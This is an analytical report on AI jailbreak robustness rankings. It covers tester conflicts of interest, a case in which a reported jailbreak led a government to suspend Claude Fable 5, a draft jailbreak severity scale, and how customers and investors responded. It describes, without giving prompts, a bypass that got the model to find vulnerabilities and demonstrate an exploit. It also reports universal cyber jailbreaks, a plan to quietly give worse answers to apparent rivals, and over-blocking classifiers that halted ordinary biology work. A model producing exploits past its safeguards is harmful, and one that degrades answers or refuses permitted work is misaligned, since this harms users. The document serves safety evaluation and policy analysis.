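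No evidence has emerged that a developer has gamed any of the three new rankings. But two of them were only days old in early December, and developers will have more reason to game them if customers start using the results.

### Choosing which version to submit

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer, shows how developers can influence a ranking once it becomes commercially important. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The version that ranked near the top was tuned for conversation, and the one Meta released to the public ranked far lower. The leaderboard's operators disputed some of the study's findings and said any developer could submit more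 models.

Selecting the best result improves the reported score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer privately tests ten versions of a model, all with a true break rate of 2%, on a test with a typical random error of half a percentage point. The lowest measured break rate will be about 1.2% on average. A buyer who saw only that result would think the model was considerably more robust than it is.

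FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis largely avoid this problem by testing closed models through the services that customers use. Gray Swan states that it runs its benchmarks on each new release and publishes every result. Its contests are less transparent, because developers have entered unreleased models and kept some of them anonymous. By December the contests had covered 147 models, while the tracker had reports on 78. Many of the others may be old models or prototypes that nobody can buy, so the difference alone is not a sign of selective reporting.

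Testing the public product doesn't guarantee that the published results are current. FAR.AI responsibly gave developers its full report before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. The prices for Grok and Gemini may therefore already have been out of date when the public saw them.

### Scores close to zero

When most good models score within a few points of each other, readers may misjudge which differences matter. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol differ by less than a point on chemical weapons, with attack success rates of 1.4% and 2.3%. But if attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 49 of them for an even chance of breaking Astra, about 30 for Sol, and about 12 for Gemini 4 Neon.

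The difference between Astra and Sol might also be luck. If Gray Swan had made 1,000 independent attempts on each model, a gap of 0.9 points could easily arise by chance, but with 10,000 attempts it almost certainly would not. A ranking should show the margin of error beside each score and treat models as tied when the test can't separate them. FAR.AI in effect reported a tie when it gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 the same minimum price instead of ranking one above the other.

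### Testers with something to sell

Several ranking bodies do business with the companies they rank. Four developers, for example, paid for the prizes in Gray Swan's October contest. In early December, Gray Swan added prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which is apparently protected by Gray Swan's own technology. If so, Gray Swan is ranking its own work alongside other companies' work. It publishes an independence policy and invites readers to report errors.

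F5's scores come from its own red-teaming product, and a company that sells protection benefits when models look risky. A tester that works for developers benefits when its clients look safe, so buyers can't assume that commercial testers all err in the same direction.

Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of AI risks that it drew up with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make models. Its other supporters include Reflection AI, several security vendors and Gray Swan. The list's five broad risk areas nearly match the five Gray Swan uses for general risks, so the two rankings are not based on fully independent judgments about which harms matter.

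Rules for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies suggest which financial ties to prohibit. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, would bar these evaluators from having other significant commercial business with the companies they assess and from taking any payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly rules out evaluators who own shares in the company. Gray Swan would find it difficult to meet the condition on other commercial business if it applied to rankings, and a strict version might exclude most of the people who are good at breaking models.

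Nonprofit status reduces these conflicts but doesn't remove them. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce doesn't run any of these rankings, but every ranking body could publish the same kind of figures. Evaluators can also draw suspicion for reasons other than money. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

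Buyers who doubt a tester's motives can check whether testers with different interests reach the same result. A nonprofit and a security company both found OpenAI's models harder to break than Google's, so bias probably doesn't explain that order. Grok's third place, however, comes from only one vendor's ranking and conflicts with FAR.AI's result for the previous version of Grok.

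## A case: the jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Claude Fable 5 was one of the two strongest models on FAR.AI's leaderboard in July 2026. Shortly before that, it had been offline for almost three weeks. Amazon's researchers had reported a way past its safeguards, and the US government responded with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from every customer. The parties agree on most of the dates but disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how the government handled it.

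### The launch

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, while Fable 5 went to the general public. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had repeatedly described models of this class as superhuman hackers, too dangerous for public release. The company was now relying on safeguards to make one safe to sell, and had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch.

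Fable 5 still had dangerous abilities, and the safeguards only stopped people from using them, so a bypass could matter a great deal. News headlines such as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) could give the impression that those abilities were gone.

Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak before the launch, although the AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one. The safeguards were also unusually broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an outcry over a separate plan to quietly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing rival AI models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the older Claude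 Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, every prompt went to Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore partly hid even the model's capability, which outsiders can usually measure.

### Public claims and Amazon's report

People claimed to have broken the model almost immediately, as the title of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) indicates. Matthias Urlichs, a reader of the blog, was unimpressed by a claim from Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker who has jailbroken just about every model. Urlichs thought it mattered more that Pliny had apparently needed his whole collection of tricks and a great deal of experience. If Urlichs was right, the break was evidence that Fable 5 was fairly hard to jailbreak.

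In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, Anthropic disputed the importance of the early claims, saying that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either a harmless answer or a minor finding that did not depend on the model's special abilities. In July Anthropic added that it doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives the model, because it publishes those instructions itself. Some of what circulates online as a jailbreak is therefore not a failure of the safeguards.

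Amazon's finding had much larger consequences. According to Fortune, Amazon's researchers documented a jailbreak that gave users information they could use in a cyberattack, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call scheduled on another topic.

In Fortune's account of the call, which comes from two people familiar with Amazon, the warning sounds almost accidental. It sounds more deliberate in The Decoder, which cites The Information and Axios in reporting that Jassy and executives from other technology companies took their concerns directly to senior officials. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions another reported concern, unauthorised access from China.

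Amazon's motives are unclear. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Axios asks why Amazon would do such damage to a company in which it is a major investor. Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it stood to lose business from the suspension, but it develops its own AI models too. These mixed interests make it hard to argue that Amazon exaggerated the problem for commercial gain. They also make Amazon an odd third-party tester, with none of the independence rules that evaluators have begun to adopt.

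### The order

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies it as a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

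An export control is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could misuse a bypassed model as easily as a foreign one. The order did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5. They lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had most of the abilities a jailbreak of Fable 5 might unlock. Both features of the order suggest officials were worried about foreign access to the underlying model as well as about the jailbreak, which would fit the reports about China.

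Anthropic and the White House give very different accounts of the hours before the letter. flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*, a blog post critical of the government, relays Anthropic's version, in which officials called at 1:30 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and provided no details of the threat. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The letter came almost four hours after the call, which left time for such an appeal, but Anthropic denies that officials made one. The Decoder reports that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily, which fits both accounts.

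### What counts as a serious jailbreak

Neither side denies that the researchers got past a safeguard. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about whether this was dangerous.

David Sacks, who had recently left his job as the White House's AI adviser, defended the order in a post that *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) quotes. "Fable is Mythos with guardrails", he wrote, so if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities will get them. He added that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that those abilities were formidable. He also accused the company of refusing to fix the jailbreak before the government acted.

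His argument gives officials a reason to worry more about a well-defended model than about a poorly defended one. Suppose 1% of attackers get past the safeguards of a model that could help each of them do $1bn of damage, while 50% get past those of a less capable model that could help each do only $10m. The expected damage per attacker is $10m for the first model and $5m for the second.

This calculation applies to Fable 5 only if the bypass reached the dangerous abilities, and Anthropic says it did not. On 12 June the company described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as minor, relatively simple and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. By 30 June, Anthropic had tested this more fully and found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight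 models it listed, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic and its critics were in effect using different tests. The Amazon finding was plainly a jailbreak by the test of whether the model did something its safeguards were supposed to prevent. The other test is whether the user gained an ability he could not easily get elsewhere, and if Anthropic's comparison is right, he gained almost nothing.

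Anthropic also does less well on the first test than its description of the incident suggests. The company called the bypass a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work and reached no further than the safety margin. That description fits the search for simple vulnerabilities, which Anthropic classes as low-risk. But its published categories class exploit development as high-risk, which it intends to block, and it says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Demonstrating an exploit for a simple, known flaw may be harmless, but it seems to fall in the category Anthropic intends to block.

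The second test is also incomplete. Eight other models can do the same task, which is good evidence that this output was not dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have unlocked, because researchers may choose an easy task just to show that a bypass works. To settle the question, somebody would have to try the bypass on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such ability and that it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, but it has not published how many harder tasks anyone tried.

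### What security experts said

CyberScoop reports that dozens of cybersecurity experts sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter urging the administration to "Free Fable". One of them was Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, which helps organisations handle software flaws. She argued that defenders need the best available tools because they have to find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster.

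Moussouris's opinion carries particular weight because she had read Amazon's paper. According to flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, she considered the order misguided and was apparently the only person outside the government agencies, presumably besides people at Amazon and Anthropic, who had read the paper. The same post claims that the officials responsible had not read it, but a blog so hostile to the order is not a strong source for that.

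The other signatories' views are better evidence of how useful Fable 5 was than of how serious the jailbreak was. Moussouris wrote that they would stake their reputations on the view that the controls were a mistake "whatever the paper says". That is a judgement about whether the controls did more harm than good, made by people whose work had just become harder. It could be correct even if the jailbreak was worse than Anthropic believed.

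Senator Mark Warner questioned the government's motives. He told CyberScoop that the administration had often been willing to weaken export controls and had been openly hostile to Anthropic. Axios also describes the episode as part of a long-running conflict between the administration and the company. This history is a reason for caution in treating the order as a technical judgment, but it doesn't show that officials' security concerns were insincere.

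### The repair and the return

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, with access limited to approved users in place of strong resistance to jailbreaks.

To bring Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

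The 99% figure shows that Anthropic repaired the reported weakness. But Nasr and colleagues found that other defences with near-perfect scores against known attacks often did not keep those scores against attacks adapted to them.

It is also unclear how much danger the repair removed. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and in Anthropic's tests it was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. A user might therefore get much the same help as before. The repair makes more sense as a precaution against someone extending the technique to harder tasks, or as a concession to get the order lifted.

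After the model returned, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and pointed out that bugs do not disappear when a model refuses more requests to look for them. Anthropic later narrowed its separate blocks on biology, which had started with a classifier it called very broad.

The most favourable evidence about the safeguards came from CAISI, the government's testing centre. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This endorsement is useful because CAISI does not depend on Anthropic for money. But the public got it in Anthropic's words, when the company most needed to reassure its customers, and without being told how many hours the testing took or how the safeguards compared with those of other models.

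CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. The department's specialists, by Anthropic's account, rated the original safeguards highly, but its Secretary restricted the model after someone got past them. The two positions are consistent if the Secretary acted before the specialists had examined the report, or if even extraordinarily strong safeguards were not strong enough for a model this capable. In the second case, developers would have no clear idea what standard they have to meet.

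Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, before release. It promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. These arrangements should make a surprise like Amazon's less likely, but they don't give customers any new information.

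### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Developers had no common standard for which findings to fix first, and governments had none for when to intervene. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon and others. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the scale as a tool to help companies and governments discuss these risks.

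The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | One technique works on many |
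| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the provisional level if they think it is too low for the danger, for example because no quick fix exists, but they cannot lower it.

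Capability gain matters more than the other axes. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain is 0 because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the jailbreak is CJS-0. The same jailbreak would have scored higher in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Reviewers could also have raised its level, since Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so. The model behaves the same way in both cases, but an attacker today has other ways to find the flaw.

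Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea of scoring jailbreaks by severity to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The post argues that a problem nobody will ever fully solve needs a standard measure of severity, and that the security industry took two decades to learn this. One difference is that a flaw's CVSS base score does not fall as detection improves, so Log4Shell still has the maximum of 10.

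On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would have a capability gain of zero and rank as CJS-0. The draft scale therefore adopts the company's position in its dispute with the government. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is less urgent, so this doesn't make the scale wrong. But the scorer has to decide which tools count as widely available and how many harder tasks to try before concluding that the gain is zero. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in both decisions.

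Because the baseline moves, jailbreaks of a better-defended model drop down the severity scale if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, since the same help is then widely available. The lower score correctly describes the risk an attacker poses, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly argues that the weakest model sets the level of safety for the whole field. But a low score can then reflect a rival's carelessness as much as a developer's own effort. A buyer who wants to know how hard a model is to break would still need a measure such as expert hours or cost.

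The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, proposed its own version on 10 November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to the same scoring system for software flaws. Its criteria of capability gain, scope and ease of deployment closely resemble the main parts of Anthropic's draft. A scale backed by the industry is harder to dismiss as one company's defence of its own product, but the developers whose models it would grade still did the most to shape it. It will also be of limited use in a dispute like the one in June unless governments accept it too.

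### Why the order fell on a strong model

The suspension had an immediate commercial effect that no leaderboard has matched. Anthropic had to withdraw a model that it said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Customers lost access because the government removed the model, not because they learned that its safeguards were weak and chose to leave. Even customers who had never heard of the jailbreak were cut off.

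The order also didn't single out a weak product. Fable 5 withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in a study that found Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheap to break. FAR.AI may have tested Fable 5 after the repair, since the model was offline for more than half of June. Still, the original safeguards were probably not weak by industry standards, given CAISI's reported opinion of them.

There was probably no similar order against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, since one would have been major news and both developers have since released newer models. GPT-5.6 is an even closer comparison. The AI Security Institute broke it in every round of testing before launch, and OpenAI released it just over a week after the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. OpenAI had first worked to block each reported jailbreak, which may have satisfied officials. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak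 that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, which remained on the market. On any of the proposed scales, a universal jailbreak should be more serious than the narrow one Amazon reported, if the two models are about equally capable.

Officials could have had good reasons to treat the models differently. Grok and Gemini may have had less dangerous abilities to unlock, and Sacks's argument depends on those abilities as well as on the strength of the safeguards. The reports about China, the timing of Jassy's call and the government's poor relations with Anthropic may also have mattered. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered, so another developer can't easily learn from the case how robust its own model needs to be.

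Whether a penalty encourages better safeguards depends on what triggers it. Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases would stop across the industry, because every company's safeguards have such weaknesses. A suspension that any jailbreak can trigger threatens developers with strong and weak safeguards alike, so it gives none of them a reason to improve. A suspension triggered only by universal jailbreaks that experts find within a set number of hours would fall mostly on developers with weak safeguards.

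Even a poorly aimed penalty can bring improvements. Anthropic fixed the reported weakness in about two weeks and opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks that doesn't require a nondisclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute that openness to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, since Anthropic kept stricter terms for biology. The suspension may also have made developers fear outside findings, including those from their own partners. Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak before the government acted, but the model still went offline.

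## How customers, investors and developers have responded to robustness results

The suspension of Fable 5 took the model away from every customer, whatever they thought of its safeguards, so it shows little about what customers would choose. Their complaints, and the changes developers made in response, are better evidence. Business customers have pressed Anthropic hard about the burdens its safeguards impose, but there is little public sign of similar pressure over how strong the safeguards are.

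### What business customers asked for

In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch post for the model's next version, Anthropic responded to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. For safeguards, it announced fewer false positives. Customers may also have asked for better protection against attackers, but a company has little reason to publicize that complaint.

The pressure was clearest over data retention. Anthropic kept 30 days of Fable 5 traffic to catch sophisticated attackers, who can spread a task over many sessions and accounts so that no single request looks dangerous. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned business buyers that the policy was a huge adjustment. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why. A business that lets another vendor hold its data may have to notify its own customers and update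 contracts, and strict rules can govern who reads material such as privileged legal documents.

Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that Anthropic's business customers could now store their own data. Anthropic redesigned its data retention system with more than 100 customers after what CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called enterprise pushback. Anthropic's software still scans traffic for signs of misuse, but customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts and review the warnings themselves. According to The Stack, OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic announced its own.

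Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. The company had argued that it could not detect the most sophisticated misuse if it discarded data immediately, so it was giving up part of a safeguard for these customers, apparently to keep their business. The added risk may have been small, since a large bank is unlikely to be planning a cyberattack. But criminals steal businesses' login details, and Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved such thefts.

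The redesign also made the monitoring easier to sell, because it now protects customers as well as guarding against misuse. If thieves use a bank's account to plan an attack, the bank now gets the warning.

Anthropic published endorsements from many of the companies it had consulted. The companies praise control over logs, encryption keys and access, and none mentions how hard the model is to jailbreak. This is weak evidence that they don't care about jailbreaks, because the product concerns data storage and Anthropic chose the quotations. But it does suggest a problem with any survey that asks business buyers to rank security against price and capability, because a bank that ranks security first may be thinking of who can read its data rather than of jailbreaks.

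Researchers could measure separately how much buyers value resistance to jailbreaks and to prompt injection by asking them to choose between pairs of models. The models would differ in price, capability, false positives, resistance to prompt injection and the hours an expert needs to jailbreak them. If buyers were equally likely to choose either of two otherwise identical models when one cost $1 more and took ten hours longer to jailbreak, those ten hours would be worth $1 to them. The theory of externalities predicts that buyers would pay much more for resistance to prompt injection than for resistance to misuse.

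Forrester also told buyers that Anthropic, not the customer, sets the scope, sensitivity and reliability of Fable 5's guardrails, and that buyers would still need their own protections. This advice is sensible against prompt injection, but a customer's guardrails can't stop strangers from misusing the same model elsewhere. Following it therefore doesn't reward the developer with the best safeguards against misuse.

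### Usage and revenue after published results

It is hard to tell from DeepSeek's usage whether customers cared about its poor robustness result from CAISI in 2025. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and run them privately, so nobody can count all of its users. The result also came with a warning from the US Commerce Secretary against relying on foreign AI, which could have put off customers who didn't care about jailbreaks.

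A fairer test would compare DeepSeek with similarly cheap Chinese models that had received no bad result. If DeepSeek's share of usage fell by four percentage points while theirs fell by three, the bad result could explain about one point of DeepSeek's drop. That estimate would be uncertain if one of the companies had released a better model or cut its prices in the same months. DeepSeek showed little sign of responding to the result, since FAR.AI later found that a jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on a newer one.

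Anthropic's revenue is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that it grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8bn, which was slow for the company. The problems he mentions include Fable's data retention, unpopular Opus models, an impressive new model from OpenAI and possibly a seasonal dip. Anthropic and OpenAI had tied for first on FAR.AI's leaderboard in July, so that ranking can't explain why Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter.

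### The loosening of the biology blocks

Customers had a more visible effect on false positives. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

The blocks also lowered the scores that customers use to compare capability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis ran its general intelligence index on Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks instead. The benchmarking company Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A developer that tightens its safeguards can therefore fall in the rankings that buyers already follow.

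In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut these fallbacks by about 85%. Users could then ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and school biology, while requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. The change was probably not only a response to complaints, since Anthropic had called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal" at launch and promised to reduce false positives.

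The new classifier's effect on jailbreak robustness is unknown. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research requests, but its announcement didn't include a miss rate or any results from people trying to get past the classifier.

An 85% cut in false positives may or may not weaken security. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score and blocks anything above 1. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Raising the threshold to 2 would cut false positives by about 85%, but it would also let more harmful requests through unless the developer retrained the classifier so that harmful requests averaged 5.

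| Classifier | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Points an attacker must take off a typical harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.9% | 0.13% | 3 |
| Higher cut-off only | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2 |
| Higher cut-off and retraining | 2.3% | 0.13% | 3 |

Both changes cut false positives by about 86%. Raising the cut-off alone makes the classifier miss 17 times as many harmful requests and lets attackers disguise their requests less, while retraining has neither drawback. Anthropic describes a mixture of the two, in which it narrowed the safety margin and the classifier became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. Only a new test by skilled attackers could show how much the change weakened security, if at all. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in June and July, so its biology result applies to a classifier that Anthropic has since replaced.

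Anthropic also loosened its cybersecurity blocks. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1, partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits. Finding vulnerabilities was half of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in the report that led to the model's suspension, and that half would no longer count as a jailbreak under the new policy. A drop in interventions can therefore result from a change in what the developer permits as well as from a more accurate classifier.

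### Investors and insurers

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its planned share sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, including the misuse of Claude for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure. She quotes a warning of "significant reputational harm" from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to permit every lawful use of its models. Anthropic said the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. This warning links reputation to a dispute with the government, not to a failed safety test, but Nolan describes only five risks and the filing may contain many others.

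Jailbreaks briefly became an investor issue in June, when Fortune (2026) discussed the suspension of Fable 5 as a risk to the share sale. The threat to investors was the loss of the product. That same month, PitchBook (2026), which supplies data to investors, scored Anthropic on five dimensions that did not include safeguards. PitchBook's concerns included the company's governance and its dependence on a few suppliers.

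Anthropic's value has risen despite poor safety ratings. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, and that the company then gained more than $900bn in value. Investors may not have known about the grades, or may have cared more about revenue. The grades also covered the company's policies, so they are weak evidence of how investors would treat a model that was easy to jailbreak.

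Public shareholders might even push for weaker safeguards. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts could come to see Anthropic as "slow and too safe" if a competitor released a more powerful model first. But shareholders would have trouble outvoting the founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company will carry 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust will elect most of the board. Shareholders could still sell their stock, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in shares.

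Economists often measure investors' reactions with an event study, which compares a share's movement after some news with the movement expected from changes in the wider market. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares to study before its offering. Google's parent company does, but it has so many other businesses that the effect of a Gemini jailbreak on its share price would be hard to detect. If shares in a company worth $3tn typically move by 1.5% a day for unrelated reasons, a robustness result that cost the company $5bn would move them by less than 0.2%.

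Insurers could in principle charge developers less if they have strong safeguards. But Anthropic warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, which would weaken this incentive. Suppose a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500bn of damage, and insurers will cover at most $10bn of it. A premium equal to the expected payout would be $10m a year. Safeguards that halve the risk would save the developer $5m a year in premiums, but would prevent $250m a year of expected harm.

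Insurance suits prompt injection better, because a typical loss is smaller and the customer has a reason to report it. After enough claims, an insurer could learn which models fail most often. Red-team results would be most useful to the insurer before then, if they described the version the customer was using.

### What developers advertise

OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model had the company's "most robust safety stack to date". The AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the full release. Both can be true, because OpenAI was comparing the model with earlier OpenAI models. FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers usually make this kind of comparison, which can show that a model has improved but not how it compares with a competitor's.

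Anthropic advertised that more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing on Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* repeated the figure. SC Media reported more of the outside testers' findings. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, had used Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of the safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox after five days of work. The AI Security Institute took a few hours with the launch version to develop a jailbreak for single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and about two days to extend it to multi-step tasks.

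The launch post for Fable 5.1 shows how differently Anthropic advertises capability and robustness. A table compares the model's scores on coding, scientific research and office work with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The post compares the model's safety only with that of other Anthropic models, and it doesn't mention that Fable 5 had tied for first on FAR.AI's leaderboard a few weeks earlier. That result concerned the previous model, but companies usually advertise a first place if they think it will bring in business.

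In the post, Anthropic named Gray Swan as one of three outside organisations that had tested the cyber safeguards. It reported no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak", a weaker claim than it had made for Fable 5 in June. If "critical" means the top level of Anthropic's draft severity scale, the claim would be true even if the testers had found a jailbreak one level down.

The Fable 5.1 post spends several paragraphs on misuse safeguards but only two sentences on prompt injection, which is surprising because customers are the victims of prompt injection. One of those sentences describes Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of the same model, as Anthropic's most robust to date on an unnamed external benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview also emphasised protections against misuse. Two posts are too few to establish a pattern, and both appeared in a summer when the US government was deciding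 which models could go on sale. But they suggest that the intended readers included officials as well as customers.

### Repairs after outside findings

Developers' repairs are better evidence than their advertising that outside testing affects them, although the results have been uneven.

| Outside finding | Developer's response |
|---|---|
| Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic trained a classifier to block it before the model returned |
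| AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI worked to block each one before launch |
| FAR.AI's tests of GPT-5 and of harmful persuasion | OpenAI and Google made fixes, but Google's next model did worse |
| FAR.AI's low price for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind questioned how much the result showed |
| Mindgard's jailbreak of Grok's image generator | SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment |

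Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that OpenAI reproduced the AI Security Institute's attacks before mitigating them. A government was involved with both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, and each developer either could not sell its model freely or risked trouble if it did, until it had dealt with the finding.

Google's record shows that buyers can't be sure a fix will carry over to the next model. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI credits its tests with prompting fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of those tests measured whether models would try to persuade people of harmful views. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated it in February for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. The newest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation, but Gemini 3 Pro was worse than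 its predecessor. The test measured willingness to comply and involved no determined attacker, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

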